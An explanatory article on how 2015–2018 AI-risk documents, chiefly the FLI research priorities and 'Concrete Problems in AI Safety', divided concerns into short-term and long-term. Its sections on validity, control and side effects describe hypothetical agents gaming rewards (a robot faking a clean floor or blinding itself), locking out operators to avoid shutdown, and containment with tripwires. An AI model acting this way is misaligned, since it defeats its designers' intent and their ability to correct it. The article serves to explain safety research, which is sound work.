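# How early documents divided AI risk into short-term and long-term concerns, 2015–2018

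## What was the argument about AI risk when these documents were written?

Between January 2015 and January 2017, several groups of researchers, a Stanford University study panel and the White House published seven documents on the benefits and dangers of artificial intelligence (AI). The debate at the time involved two rather different sets of concerns. One covered lost jobs, intrusions on privacy, unfair decisions and weapons that pick their own targets, all involving software that companies and governments already used or soon would. The other was that machines as capable as people or more so, which nobody had built, might escape human control. "Short-term" (or "near-term") became a common label for the first set and "long-term" for the second, though authors put the boundary in different places. Both sets of concerns, and the practice of sorting them by date, existed before 2015.

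### The terms

The basic distinction is between AI that does one job and AI that could do any job. *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), a report by the National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates science policy across the US federal government, used *narrow AI* for systems that address a specific application, such as translating text, recognising images or driving a car. *General AI*, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), meant a hypothetical future system at least as capable as a person across the full range of cognitive tasks. Such a system could, for example, draft a contract, diagnose a rash and learn the rules of bridge from a friend, without engineers building a new system for each task.

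In 2016 the Council saw "a broad chasm" between narrow and general AI, because each narrow application had so far needed its own methods. It reported that expert guesses for when general AI would arrive ranged from 2030 to centuries away. As a caution about such guesses, it cited AI pioneer Herbert Simon's 1957 prediction that computers would beat people at chess within ten years, which ended up taking forty.

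*Superintelligence* is AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field, such as a machine that could outthink the best physicists, generals and salesmen. A chess computer doesn't qualify because, although it beats everyone at chess, it can do nothing else.

An *intelligence explosion* is rapid, sustained growth in capability as AI systems design better AI systems. The mathematician I. J. Good proposed the idea in 1965. He argued that designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine that beats people at all intellectual work could design a better machine than people could, and that machine could design a better one still. For example, one system might need a year to produce its successor, that successor a month, and the next a few days. Such acceleration depends on each improvement being large enough and quick enough to keep the process going, which the argument doesn't show.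 The Council noted in a footnote that explosive growth may not be likely or even possible, and that machine intelligence might keep rising gradually after it passed the human level.

Finally, a *time horizon* is how far into the future a document covers. Authors can set it in years. A 2016 study of city life in 2030, for example, has a horizon of about fifteen years. They can also set it by capability, for example by asking what precautions people will need once a machine can rewrite its own code, whenever that happens.

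### The AAAI panel of 2008–09

AI researchers themselves set the precedent for the later documents. In 2008 Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher and then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the oldest major scientific society for AI, commissioned a Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures. He chaired it with Bart Selman of Cornell University. AAAI lists twenty-five panel members, most of them well-known AI researchers. It asked them, among other things, to respond to concerns about "the potential for loss of human control of computer-based intelligences".

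Horvitz told The New York Times that he wanted this because the society would have to make some sort of statement sooner or later, "given the rising voice of the technorati" and of people worried about intelligent machines (*Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man*, 2009). He meant both the followers of Ray Kurzweil, who looked forward to a "singularity" of ultrasmart machines, and the people who dreaded one.

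The panel met on 21–22 February 2009 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the California coast where biologists had gathered in 1975 to discuss the hazards of recombinant DNA. The chairs liked the parallel but warned against taking it too far. The biologists had met during a moratorium on their own experiments, when their science was moving fast. According to *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009), AI researchers were openly somewhat disappointed with the pace of their field.

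Before the meeting, the members had worked for several months in three subgroups. AAAI's page lists them as "Pace, Concerns, Control, Guidelines" under David McAllester, "Potentially Disruptive Advances: Nature and Timing" under Milind Tambe, and "Ethical and Legal Challenges" under David Waltz. None of these names refers to the short or long term. In their interim report of August 2009, Horvitz and Selman called Tambe's group the "Subgroup on Shorter-Term Challenges". By 2015 AI100, the hundred-year study of AI that Horvitz went on to found at Stanford, was listing it as "Potential Disruptive Advances Over the Short-term", and the name of McAllester's group included "Longer-term". Tambe's group did deal with nearer-term disruption, but the division by date seems to have become clearer in later accounts. It was never complete, because Waltz's group covered a subject with no particular time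 frame.

McAllester's group considered fears familiar from science fiction. The panel was sceptical overall about an intelligence explosion, a "coming singularity" and large-scale loss of control. The group wanted scientists to explain to the public how unlikely such outcomes were and to turn attention back to "actionable, shorter-term challenges". Its members still felt that more research on how to understand and verify the behaviour of complex systems would be valuable. Some also wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion", so that researchers could assess its likelihood and risks. The chairs' report mentions a "rationale" for the scientists' comfort but never sets it out, which makes the verdict hard to assess as anything more than the opinion of well-placed people.

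Tambe's group proposed work on privacy, on handing control back and forth between people and machines, and on getting systems to explain their reasoning and uncertainties. It also discussed malware that could learn about its victims over long periods and then secretly act against them. The chairs knew of no such attack, but the threat was included among the shorter-term challenges, apparently because researchers could start on defences immediately. Waltz's group considered who is liable when an autonomous system does unforeseen damage, and how people are affected by dealing with machines that display feelings they don't have.

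The scepticism wasn't unanimous. *The Singularity* (2009), a post on the theoretical computer science blog Computational Complexity, reported McAllester, who chaired the group on loss of control, as saying that machines could out-think people within a couple of decades and definitely would eventually. Tom Mitchell of Carnegie Mellon University told The New York Times that he had gone in very optimistic, thinking the predictions of Kurzweil and of the pessimist Bill Joy far off, but came out wanting to be more outspoken, particularly about the vast amounts of data that others were collecting on people's private lives. Horvitz's slides, *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* (2016), summed up the finding on superintelligence as "differences on concerns", which is softer than overall scepticism. The 2009 wording probably describes the majority view fairly but doesn't convey the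 range of views.

### What changed by 2014

Technical progress explained some of the change. In *Intelligence Explosion*, slides from about five years after the panel, Selman recalled that members had felt no great urgency in 2009 and had found the warnings from outside the field "too alarmist". Since then, he reported, a good fraction of AI researchers had changed their minds, mainly because machine perception had started to work. For decades researchers had written planning and reasoning programs that assumed something else would supply the input, while actual robots could barely see or hear. Now those older techniques had input to work with. Selman also pointed to deep learning, which trains large layered networks on a great deal of data. Its core ideas dated from the mid-1980s, but it needed several orders of magnitude more computing power and data before it succeeded, and many researchers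 had given up on it. According to the National Science and Technology Council, the best system's error rate on a popular image-recognition test fell from 26 percent in 2011 to 3.5 percent in 2015, compared with 5 percent for people.

Researchers also discussed the long-run question at their own conferences. In August 2013, Stuart Russell of Berkeley, co-author of a widely used AI textbook, chaired a session called "The Future of AI: What If We Succeed?" at the field's main international meeting. The speakers included a former AAAI president and a philosopher from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, a research group that studied threats to human survival. Bryson, who also spoke, recalled the discussion as "intense but cordial" in *IJCAI 2013 Panel* (2013).

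The question reached a wider public on 1 May 2014, when the physicist Stephen Hawking and three co-authors published an opinion piece in The Independent, a British newspaper. The film *Transcendence* was in cinemas at the time. Hawking, Russell and colleagues (2014), in *Stephen Hawking*, warned that dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction would be tempting but might be "our worst mistake in history". They complained that little serious research was being done on the subject outside small non-profit institutes, and named four. One was the Future of Humanity Institute, which told its readers about the mention. Another was the Future of Life Institute, which one of the co-authors, the physicist Max Tegmark, had helped to found, so the piece was partly an appeal for support for their own side.

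Two months later the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who directed the Future of Humanity Institute, published the book *Superintelligence*. Its central comparison, as given in the Oxford Martin School's *Superintelligence* (2014), is with gorillas. People are cleverer than gorillas, though not stronger, so the fate of gorillas now depends more on people than on the gorillas themselves. If machines came to surpass people in general intelligence, the fate of people would depend on the machines in the same way. Humans do, however, have the advantage of making the first move. The comparison applies even if the machine is neither malicious nor conscious.

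Newspapers often presented a cruder version of the argument. Markoff (2015), in *Relax, the Terminator Is Far Away*, reported that Hawking, the entrepreneur Elon Musk and Microsoft's co-founder Bill Gates had all voiced alarm over "self-aware machines out to do harm to the human race". That is the plot of the Terminator films, and it differs greatly from Bostrom's gorilla analogy. Hawking's own wording encouraged this interpretation. His remark that full AI "could spell the end of the human race" still appeared two years later in a publication of the American Academy of Actuaries.

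Many in the field found this coverage exasperating. In 2009 the Computational Complexity blog had already said that the Times report on the AAAI panel read a bit like a bad science fiction story. By 2014 more was at stake, and *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz, 2014), the founding memo of AI100, asked whether anxiety that "some consider premature or erroneous" might slow or stop useful research. *A Century Long Commitment to Assessing Artificial Intelligence and Its Impact* (Grosz and Stone, 2018) later explained that the first AI100 report had deliberately given little weight to the extreme positions in the popular press, whether hopeful or gloomy. It is hard to tell how widely rank-and-file researchers shared the annoyance. Selman's account of changing minds suggests that researchers could be annoyed by the coverage and still have real concerns about AI.

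### Jobs, privacy, bias and weapons

A separate argument was going on about AI of the ordinary, narrow kind, and it needed no view about superintelligence at all.

People feared that automation would spread to work machines had never done, and that the gains would go to a few. In *Research priorities for robust and beneficial artificial intelligence*, Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2015) suggested that the resulting inequality might fall along lines of race, class and gender. The National Science and Technology Council reported that White House economists expected the damage to be greatest in lower-wage jobs.

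Privacy was already a concern in 2009, when participants at Asilomar asked what would happen if someone used AI to mine personal information from smartphones. The Council traced its concern with justice, fairness and accountability to two White House reports on big data, published in 2014. The issue was software that makes consequential decisions about people in place of officials, and bias was the most serious form of the problem. Police forces had begun to use predictive tools, and Grosz and Stone repeated the AI100 panel's warning that such tools might unjustifiably target innocent people, and its hope that well-designed ones could reduce human bias.

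Autonomous weapons were the hardest concern to classify as short-term or long-term. According to the Times, the 2009 panelists agreed that robots able to kill on their own were "either already here or will be soon". The United States had built some autonomy into its weapons for decades, but the questions under debate, such as whether a ban could be enforced and what "meaningful human control" should mean, were largely about future systems.

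These worries were easier to support with evidence than the fear of superintelligence. An investigator could test a policing tool for bias, and an economist could count jobs. Regulators and courts also already had some authority over both. The fear of superintelligence rested only on argument, which depended on premises about future machines that nobody could check.

### The documents

Anyone writing about AI risk in 2015 or 2016 had to decide where these two arguments fit. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark drafted the first document, the research priorities text that accompanied an open letter from the Future of Life Institute. Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and four colleagues followed in June 2016 with *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, and the first AI100 report, *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030*, came out that September. The White House issued the Council's survey and a companion research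 plan in October and a report on the economy in December. In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute published a set of principles after a conference at Asilomar, a separate event from the AAAI meeting held there.

| Date | Document | Author or sponsor | Intended audience | Type of text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| January 2015 | *Research priorities for robust and beneficial artificial intelligence* | Russell, Dewey and Tegmark; Future of Life Institute | AI researchers and scholars in neighbouring fields | Research agenda |
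| June 2016 | *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* | Amodei, Olah and colleagues | Machine-learning researchers | Technical paper |
| September 2016 | *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* | AI100 study panel, Stanford University | General public, industry, policymakers, AI researchers | Expert assessment |
| October 2016 | *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* | National Science and Technology Council | Federal agencies and the wider policy world | Policy survey with recommendations |
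| October 2016 | *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* | National Science and Technology Council | Federal bodies that fund research | Research strategy |
| December 2016 | *Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy* | Executive Office of the President | Economic policymakers | Policy report |
| January 2017 | Asilomar AI Principles | Future of Life Institute and conference participants | AI researchers, companies, the public | List of principles for signature |

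Many of the same people were involved in these documents and panels. Horvitz convened the AAAI panel, commented on the 2015 research priorities and founded AI100. Selman, Tom Dietterich and David Parkes served on the AAAI panel and then commented on the 2015 text. Parkes later sat on the AI100 study panel with two other 2015 commenters, the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and the lawyer Ryan Calo. Five of the study panel's seventeen members, including its chair, Peter Stone, had been on the AAAI panel, as had four of the seven members of the committee that oversaw the study panel. Russell and Tegmark co-wrote the 2014 newspaper article before they drafted the research priorities, and Tegmark's institute was also behind the Asilomar principles.

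Some of these documents share advisers and authors, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. *Concrete Problems* is an exception in its authorship. None of its six authors is on the AAAI or AI100 lists or among the people the 2015 text thanks by name.

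## What did the 2015 research priorities document call short-term and long-term?

The research priorities document grew out of a conference in San Juan, Puerto Rico, on 2–5 January 2015. The Future of Life Institute organised it, kept the press out and asked participants not to pass on each other's remarks without permission. According to the institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015), the programme had half-day sessions on the economic impact of AI, on how and when researchers might create human-level AI, on whether an intelligence explosion was "science or fiction", and on law and ethics. Bostrom, Selman, Musk and the Skype founder Jaan Tallinn spoke about the intelligence explosion.

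According to a notice from the Future of Humanity Institute (2015), the organisers also circulated an open letter. It shares its title, *Research priorities for robust and beneficial artificial intelligence*, with the longer document attached to it, but is much blander. Signatories agreed that research on making AI "robust and beneficial" was important and timely, and that researchers could start on it at once. The letter doesn't mention superintelligence, and it uses "long-term" only in the name of the AAAI panel of 2008–09. The division into short-term and long-term priorities appears only in the attachment, which Russell, Tegmark and Daniel Dewey, a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, drafted.

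The research priorities document has two main versions. The first is dated 23 January 2015, and the second appeared in the winter 2015 issue of AAAI's *AI Magazine*. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Grants Timeline* (2015), the institute opened a competition for research grants the day before the date on the first version. The institute also issued a longer companion for applicants, *A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI*, which has the same two-part division and many more questions.

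The magazine version differed little from the January one and kept the same division. It dropped some technical suggestions and added a question about whether autonomous weapons would become "the tool of choice for oppressors or terrorists". The January question about how armed forces should distribute responsibility for such weapons became a sharper one about how to keep responsibility attached to specific people. The magazine version also added a reply to critics who had called the agenda "anti-AI", a description the authors "vigorously contest".

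### A line drawn by capability

| Subject | Short-term research | Long-term research |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Economics | Forecast which jobs machines will take; compare policies for people who lose out | None |
| Law and ethics | Liability, machine ethics, weapons, privacy, professional duties | None |
| Verification ("Did I build the system right?") | Prove that a system meets its formal specification | Do the same for systems that rewrite themselves |
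| Validity ("Did I build the right system?") | Write specifications that capture what people want in one application | Match the goals of very general systems to human values |
| Security | Keep attackers out | Keep a dangerous system in, too |
| Control ("OK, I built the system wrong, can I fix it?") | Pass control between people and machines | Build systems that don't resist correction |

The long-term part begins with some AI researchers' goal of building systems that learn "with human-like breadth and surpass human performance in most cognitive tasks". Russell, Dewey and Tegmark argued that if these researchers had a non-negligible chance of succeeding "in the foreseeable future", some extra research was worth doing immediately, but they gave no more specific date. They used "long-term" for the problems this kind of machine would raise, whenever it was built. If a laboratory had built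 one in 2016, its problems would still have been long-term ones, even though they would have needed solving that year. The term didn't refer to when the research should be done either, because they wanted work on both the short-term and the long-term problems to start right away.

This had the advantage that someone who expected human-level AI in 2030 and someone who expected it in 2130 could accept the same list of problems. But "long-term" ordinarily means a long time from now, and anyone who only skimmed the headings would have read it that way.

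The short-term part of the companion survey also includes a question that, by the survey's own division, belongs in the long-term part. The question, from a list about software bugs, is how likely such bugs are to cause harm "if an otherwise-promising superintelligence project was undertaken in the medium-term".

### Verification

Verifying a system means establishing with high confidence, ideally by mathematical proof, that it satisfies stated constraints. Researchers had already done this for seL4, a complete operating-system kernel (the core program that manages everything else on a computer), which let them give a strong guarantee against crashes and unsafe operations. AI is harder to verify. A kernel's programmer knows exactly what machine it will run on, but a delivery robot's designer has only partial knowledge of the streets it will travel. If the robot also learns, the designer has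 to prove something about behaviour it hasn't acquired yet. Statistical learning theory can guarantee that the error is probably below a given level, but mostly in unrealistically simple settings, and even there the guarantees require prohibitively large samples.

The distinctive long-term problem concerns systems that modify or improve themselves, perhaps many times in a row. A project summary in the Future of Life Institute's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* explains the difficulty, which comes from mathematical logic. Suppose a system may install a new version of itself only after proving that the new version is safe, and the new version will take only actions it can prove safe. The old version can't predict exactly what a more capable system will do, so it can't check these actions one by one. It must instead prove that whatever the new version proves safe really is safe.

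If both versions use the same rules of proof, the old version has to prove that its own rules are trustworthy. It must at least show that they are consistent, because inconsistent rules can be used to prove any action "safe", including a disastrous one. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem shows that this is impossible, because no consistent formal system strong enough for basic arithmetic can prove its own consistency. The old version could approve a successor with weaker rules, but that successor could only approve one with still weaker rules, and after enough generations the rules would be too weak to prove much.

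The three authors didn't know whether anyone could overcome this. IDSIA, a Swiss AI laboratory, took it as one reason to give up on proofs. It proposed studying systems that make small, reversible changes to themselves and keep the ones that work in practice. But a change can pass every test and then fail in a situation nobody tried. The institute funded work on both approaches, which was sensible given how little anyone knew.

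### Validity

IDSIA's other complaint was that proofs rest on idealised assumptions about the world, which raises the problem of validity. A verification theorem has the form "if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then behaviour satisfies requirements ψ", so an engineer can prove one correctly and still build a bad machine.

A system proven to meet requirements ψ under assumptions φ can still fail in two ways. First, φ may be false. A proof that a car will always stop in time on a dry road does not apply on ice. Second, ψ may be wrong, which the document illustrates with an example from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook. A robot vacuum cleaner that is told to clean up as much dirt as possible, and can empty its own container, will repeatedly dump the dirt and clean it up again.

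Suppose a room contains 100 grams of dirt and a robot scores one point for each gram it collects. If it cleans the floor once and stops, it scores 100. If it then dumps the dirt and collects it again nine times, it scores 1,000, but the floor ends up no cleaner and is dirtier after each dump until the robot cleans it again. In this example, φ might be that the floor is flat and the sensors work, and ψ that the robot collects as much dirt as it can in the time available. Both conditions are satisfied, and the theorem is true.

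The engineer can fix this by scoring the cleanliness of the floor instead of the dirt collected. But the engineer can't prove that this new measure is right either, because nobody has a formal definition of "desirable" to compare it with. "Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" notes that people who verify software often find correct specifications harder to write than correct code.

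The same fault returns in the long-term part, where it is worse partly because the formal requirement, ψ, is much harder to write. A clean floor is fairly easy to specify, but designers of an agent that acts in many areas of life would need something like a utility function (a numerical score for every outcome) that covered an entire body of law. Encoding even a literal version of the law was far beyond anyone's ability in 2015, and the result would have worked badly because legislators assume that people will interpret laws flexibly. The magazine version adds that those people presumably share background values that a machine may lack.

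Second, a more capable system is better at finding the gap between the score and the intention. The research priorities document predicts that sophisticated agents will manipulate their reward signals or take direct control of them. It compares this to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Suppose a camera judges whether the repaired vacuum cleaner has cleaned the floor. A simple robot has to clean the floor because it has no other way to change the picture. A cleverer one might hold a photograph of a clean floor in front of the lens. This would satisfy ψ because the engineers defined it by what the camera sees, though they meant it to describe the floor.

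One possible remedy was inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system infers what people want from what they do, so that nobody has to write ψ by hand. But as Owain Evans pointed out in a project summary in the Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched*, the existing algorithms assumed that people always choose what is best for them. Under that assumption, a program that observed a procrastinator would presumably infer that he didn't want to finish his work.

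Under validity, the short-term and long-term problems differ more in how much damage they could do than in kind. "Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" says that in more powerful systems these failures "could carry correspondingly higher costs". Someone who learned how to write a goal that a household robot couldn't cheat on would have made at least some progress on the long-term problem. The Gödel obstacle is different, because it arises only when a system has to prove things about its own successors.

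### Security and control

The short-term security work was mostly familiar. As AI systems took on critical jobs, attackers would have more targets, and they would probably use AI themselves. "Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" called for software without the kind of flaw behind the Heartbleed bug, which had exposed private data on many web servers the year before, and for AI tools to detect intrusions and analyse malware.

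The 2015 research priorities document left open whether further progress in AI would make security easier or harder overall. Its long-term part added the idea of defending against the AI system itself. If the problems of validity and control remained unsolved, operators might have to run a powerful AI inside a "container" that limited its effects on the outside world. If no container could hold every possible system, designers might do better to develop one particular system and its container together, so that the weaknesses of each could inform the design of the other. The companion survey divided containment into software, hardware and "psychological" types, with further headings for tripwires and for detecting an intent to deceive.

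In the short term, the question of control was whether a person or the machine should be in charge. For vehicles and weapons, it might be desirable to keep a person "in the loop", approving each decision, or "on the loop", supervising and able to step in. Self-driving cars were a good way to study how a machine should hand over control to a person.

The long-term version concerns a machine that might have a reason not to hand over control. A system picks whichever actions best complete its task. If someone switches it off or gives it another task, it won't complete the first one, so actions that prevent the interruption will tend to score higher. Suppose a system schedules deliveries and gets one point for each parcel. Its expected score this week is 1,000 points if it keeps running and 300 if its operators shut it down on Tuesday. If it would lose only 10 points by locking them out, it would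 still expect to score 990, so it would lock them out even though nobody had programmed it to protect itself.

Systems that don't tend to avoid being shut down are *corrigible*, and the document called research on them "tractable and useful". It suggested designing the scoring so that a system gains nothing by avoiding a shutdown. A capable system might also accumulate information, security and freedom of action whatever its goal was, because these help with almost any task. To counter this, the document suggested giving systems goals of limited scope. It also suggested studying steep discounting, since a system that puts almost no value on next year's results has less reason to stockpile for next year. Much of this depends on the system being a consistent maximiser with a good model of its own situation. But the document also proposed experiments on simple systems that show such subgoals,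 so even this work could start with much less capable systems.

The research priorities document names superintelligence and the intelligence explosion only at the very end of its section on control, mostly in quotations from the AAAI panel, including its "overall skepticism", and then from the founding memo of AI100. The companion survey is much more direct. Near the start of its long-term part, it describes general AI and superintelligence as "a very real possibility" and uses chimpanzees to make the point that Bostrom had made with gorillas.

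### The home-insurance argument

The 2015 research priorities document also answered the objection that such machines were too unlikely to worry about. It conceded that estimates varied widely, but argued that few researchers would confidently call the chance negligible, given the record of such predictions. In 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear energy as "moonshine", and according to the magazine version, Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction less than 24 hours later. The document also argued that even a low probability could justify a modest amount of research, just as a non-negligible chance of a house fire justifies spending a modest amount on home insurance.

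Suppose a house is worth $300,000 and has a one-in-a-thousand chance of burning down in a given year. The expected loss is $300. A family might reasonably pay $400 for insurance, even if they are almost certain there won't be a fire, because losing the house would ruin them.

The calculation for AI needs more terms. Let p be the chance that researchers build such a system in the foreseeable future, q the chance that it then does enormous harm if nobody has prepared, L the size of that harm in dollars, and r the fraction of the risk that the research removes. On a simple expected-value view, the research is worth funding if p × q × r × L is greater than its cost. With p and q at 10 percent each, L at $10 trillion and r at one in a thousand, the product is $100 million. The institute's first round of grants came to about $7 million, and some of that went to short-term work. On these figures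 the research is worth far more than it cost, but the figures are made up, and nobody knew the real ones.

"Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" compares the chance that AI research succeeds to the chance of a house fire. The analogy is flawed because a house fire does damage, whereas a sceptic can grant that human-level AI is coming and still deny that it will do any harm. To answer that sceptic, the document also needed to address the probability that successful AI would cause harm. Its sections on validity and control amount to an argument about that probability, but it never connects them to the analogy.

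The analogy also leaves out r. An insurer has to pay out by contract, whereas research may achieve nothing. If r is one in a million instead of one in a thousand, the benefit in the example drops from $100 million to $100,000, and the grants look like a waste. Open Philanthropy, which helped fund the programme, wrote in *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) that the most significant risk was that the research might not turn out to be useful.

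Rutherford's mistake shows that an eminent scientist can be wrong to rule something out. It doesn't give a value for p, and one can pick examples that point the other way, such as Herbert Simon's forecast about chess.

Researchers might be able to put off work on superintelligence until they know what the machines look like. Owen Cotton-Barratt made this point in the summary of a project that the institute funded. He wrote that long-term problems can wait for extra people to take them up, whereas anyone who puts off near-term work loses the chance to do it. His team planned to model the trade-off. It expected direct work on safety to be the better investment if human-level AI was coming soon, and theory and capacity-building to be better if it was far away. If that is right, what to fund depends heavily on when human-level AI arrives, which a division based on capability doesn't take into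 account.

The argument still supports spending a little on long-term work, which is all that "Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" claimed, but it gives no reason to prefer that work to short-term work.

### The missing long-term economics and law

Oddly, the document gives economics and law no long-term part. Machines that surpass people at most cognitive tasks would surely disrupt employment more than self-driving cars would. AI Impacts, a forecasting project that won one of the institute's grants, wrote in its summary that such machines would "very likely" leave people unemployable. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark gave no reason for the omission.

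Part of the explanation may be that the short-term economics already looked far ahead. The document asked what allows people to flourish when they don't need to work, with the aristocrats of antiquity and present-day citizens of Qatar as examples, and it called for research on a basic income. Much of the long-term economics was probably already there, misplaced under the short-term heading.

The Future of Life Institute considered weapons urgent. By August 2015, according to its *Summer 2015 Newsletter* (2015), it had published a separate open letter calling for a global ban on offensive autonomous weapons. That urgency would explain why weapons were in the short-term half of the research priorities document, but not why they were absent from the long-term half.

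Another possibility is that the authors included only what someone could work on immediately. A logician can study self-reference without a self-improving machine, while a labour economist or a lawyer needs actual jobs or cases. This explanation fits the text fairly well, but the companion survey complicates it with separate parts on forecasting and on "policy and collaboration" that belong to neither the short term nor the long term. The institute evidently did see non-technical questions about advanced AI but didn't class them as economics or law.

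The long-term half is almost entirely about whether people can control a machine, and hardly addresses which people would control it. The document refers to aligning powerful systems with "our own values and preferences" as if everyone agreed on those. If validity just means doing what a system's owners want, a very capable weapon that its makers have verified and secured, and that always obeys its commander, could satisfy all four headings and still be a catastrophe for everyone else.

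### Signatures and grants

The first benefit of separating short-term from long-term concerns was signatures. AI Magazine reported nearly 7,000, and the institute later counted more than 8,000. The signatories included Yann LeCun of Facebook, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Oren Etzioni of the Allen Institute for AI, and Tom Dietterich, then president of AAAI. Bostrom also signed, as did Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a small non-profit that worked on superintelligence, and Horvitz and Selman, who had chaired the sceptical panel of 2009.

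The signatures are weaker evidence of agreement than they appear, because signing the letter committed researchers to very little. Someone who cared only about self-driving cars could sign it in good conscience. Musk read more into the letter, which doesn't contain the word "safety". When he pledged $10 million to the institute, he said, "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important", as quoted by Kumar (2015) in *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*.

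Using the same headings for short-term and long-term research did more than the letter to make superintelligence research respectable. An engineer who worked on verification could find the next problem in her field under the same heading in the long-term section. Proposals about machines that nobody had built appeared alongside operating-system kernels and car software, in a journal that most AI researchers knew.

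Money followed quickly. The call for proposals, in the Future of Life Institute's *Grants RFP Overview* (2015), relied directly on the letter. It excluded work on making AI more capable, and Communications of the ACM reported that most awards would be between $100,000 and $500,000. Nearly 300 applicants responded. On 1 July 2015 the institute announced 37 winning projects and about $7 million, made up of $6 million from Musk's pledge and $1,186,000 from Open Philanthropy. (The institute's later grants page gives $6.5 million, without accounting for the difference.)

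The announcement listed the awards by type, such as projects and centres, and not as short-term or long-term. In the document's sense, Heather Roff's study of human control over weapons and Peter Asaro's study of liability were clearly short-term, while Seth Baum's model of the routes to superintelligence and the AI Impacts project were clearly long-term. AI Impacts received $49,310, according to *New funding for AI Impacts* (Grace, 2015). The $1.5 million for a strategic research centre under Bostrom was about a fifth of the total.

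Many other projects can't be classified as either short-term or long-term. Dietterich wanted AI systems to behave cautiously in situations their designers hadn't foreseen, which matters for a car today and would matter more for a superintelligence. Evans planned to test his algorithms on real human choices and also to ask whether they could ever learn "the entirety of human values". Any exact split would be partly arbitrary, and much of the programme was useful for both short-term and long-term concerns.

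The grants' results were respectable but hard to judge. Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017) repeats the institute's count of 43 peer-reviewed papers and 87 workshops. It also reports that an official of the National Science Foundation, which funds much of American computer science, had contacted Russell partly because of the open letter. Open Philanthropy had grown more concerned that some researchers might describe work they were going to do anyway as safety research. In 2015 it had noticed that deep learning, the technique behind most of the recent progress, was somewhat under-represented among the winners. It suspected that small budgets had led some strong applicants to withdraw.

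Dario Amodei, a technical adviser to the foundation, sat on the review panel. He spoke up for eleven first-round proposals, ten of which advanced and four of which won grants. Paul Christiano and Jacob Steinhardt had both attended the Puerto Rico conference, signed the letter and received money from the programme. A year later, all three co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* with three others. That paper cites the 2015 document and acknowledges Christiano's grant, so the two documents aren't independent.

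## Why did "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" sort risks by cause and not by date?

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, June 2016) dropped the earlier division into short-term and long-term work and grouped problems by the point in a system's design where something goes wrong, whenever that might happen. Its six authors worked at Google Brain (Google's deep-learning research group), OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, and they wrote for people who train machine-learning systems. They never defended sorting by cause rather than date at any length, but their reasons are fairly clear from how they treated each problem and from what Amodei and Olah said about the paper that summer.

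### What counts as an accident

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" defines an *accident* as unintended and harmful behaviour that comes from the poor design of a machine-learning system. The designer had a task in mind, perhaps only roughly, but the system did something harmful and unexpected. The definition sets no date or minimum size for the harm, so it covers both a broken vase and a city-wide blackout.

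Most of the classification depends on the *objective function*, the formula that scores how well a system is doing. Amodei gave examples in Conn's *Transcript* (2016), a conversation the Future of Life Institute published that August. A speech recogniser's score might be the share of words it gets right, and the score of a program that plays the board game Go might be the share of games it wins. In *reinforcement learning*, the branch of machine learning that most concerned the authors, a system acts, receives a numerical reward and adjusts its behaviour to get more.

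"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" gives three sources of accidents. The objective may be wrong, in which case even a perfect learner with unlimited data would do harm. The designer may know the right objective, or know a person who can judge the results, but find it impractical to check often, so the system has to extrapolate from a few samples. Or the objective may be right, but the system may still do damage while it learns, or because it learned from too little data or the wrong data.

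The paper illustrates all this with a fictional robot that cleans an office.

| Source of the accident | Problem | What the robot might do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong objective | Side effects | Knock over a vase because it can clean faster that way |
| Wrong objective | Reward hacking | Disable its vision so that it finds no messes |
| Objective too expensive to check often | Scalable oversight | Throw out a stray phone along with the sweet wrappers |
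| Bad behaviour during learning | Safe exploration | Try a wet mop on an electrical outlet |
| Bad behaviour during learning | Distributional shift | Clean an office with chemicals fit for a factory |

### Side effects

Suppose the robot gets 10 points for moving a box across a room and loses one point for each second it takes beyond the quickest route's time. A vase stands on that route, and going around it takes one extra second. The robot scores 10 if it goes through the vase and 9 if it goes around, so a well-trained robot breaks the vase. The designer never decided that vases were worthless, but leaving them out of the formula has the same effect.

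A penalty for breaking vases wouldn't stop the robot from shorting out a socket or damaging a wall, and nobody can list every kind of damage. Amodei and colleagues hoped for a general remedy because very different jobs have similar side effects. A robot that paints, for example, also needs to avoid knocking over furniture.

One proposal is to penalise change. The simplest version measures the distance d(sᵢ, s₀) between the room's current state, sᵢ, and its starting state, s₀, and subtracts points accordingly. If the robot loses 5 points for breaking the vase, the direct route now scores 5 and the detour still scores 9 (ignoring the box, which moves either way). But the robot also loses points when people change the room. If someone puts a cup of coffee on a desk, the robot can get its points back by removing the cup, or avoid the loss by keeping people out.

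A better version compares the room with how it would have looked if the robot had done nothing. The cup would have been there anyway, so the robot is not penalized for it. But it is hard to define "doing nothing" for a robot that is halfway through carrying something heavy. The result also depends on how the designer describes the room, since a spinning fan might count as constant or as constantly changing.

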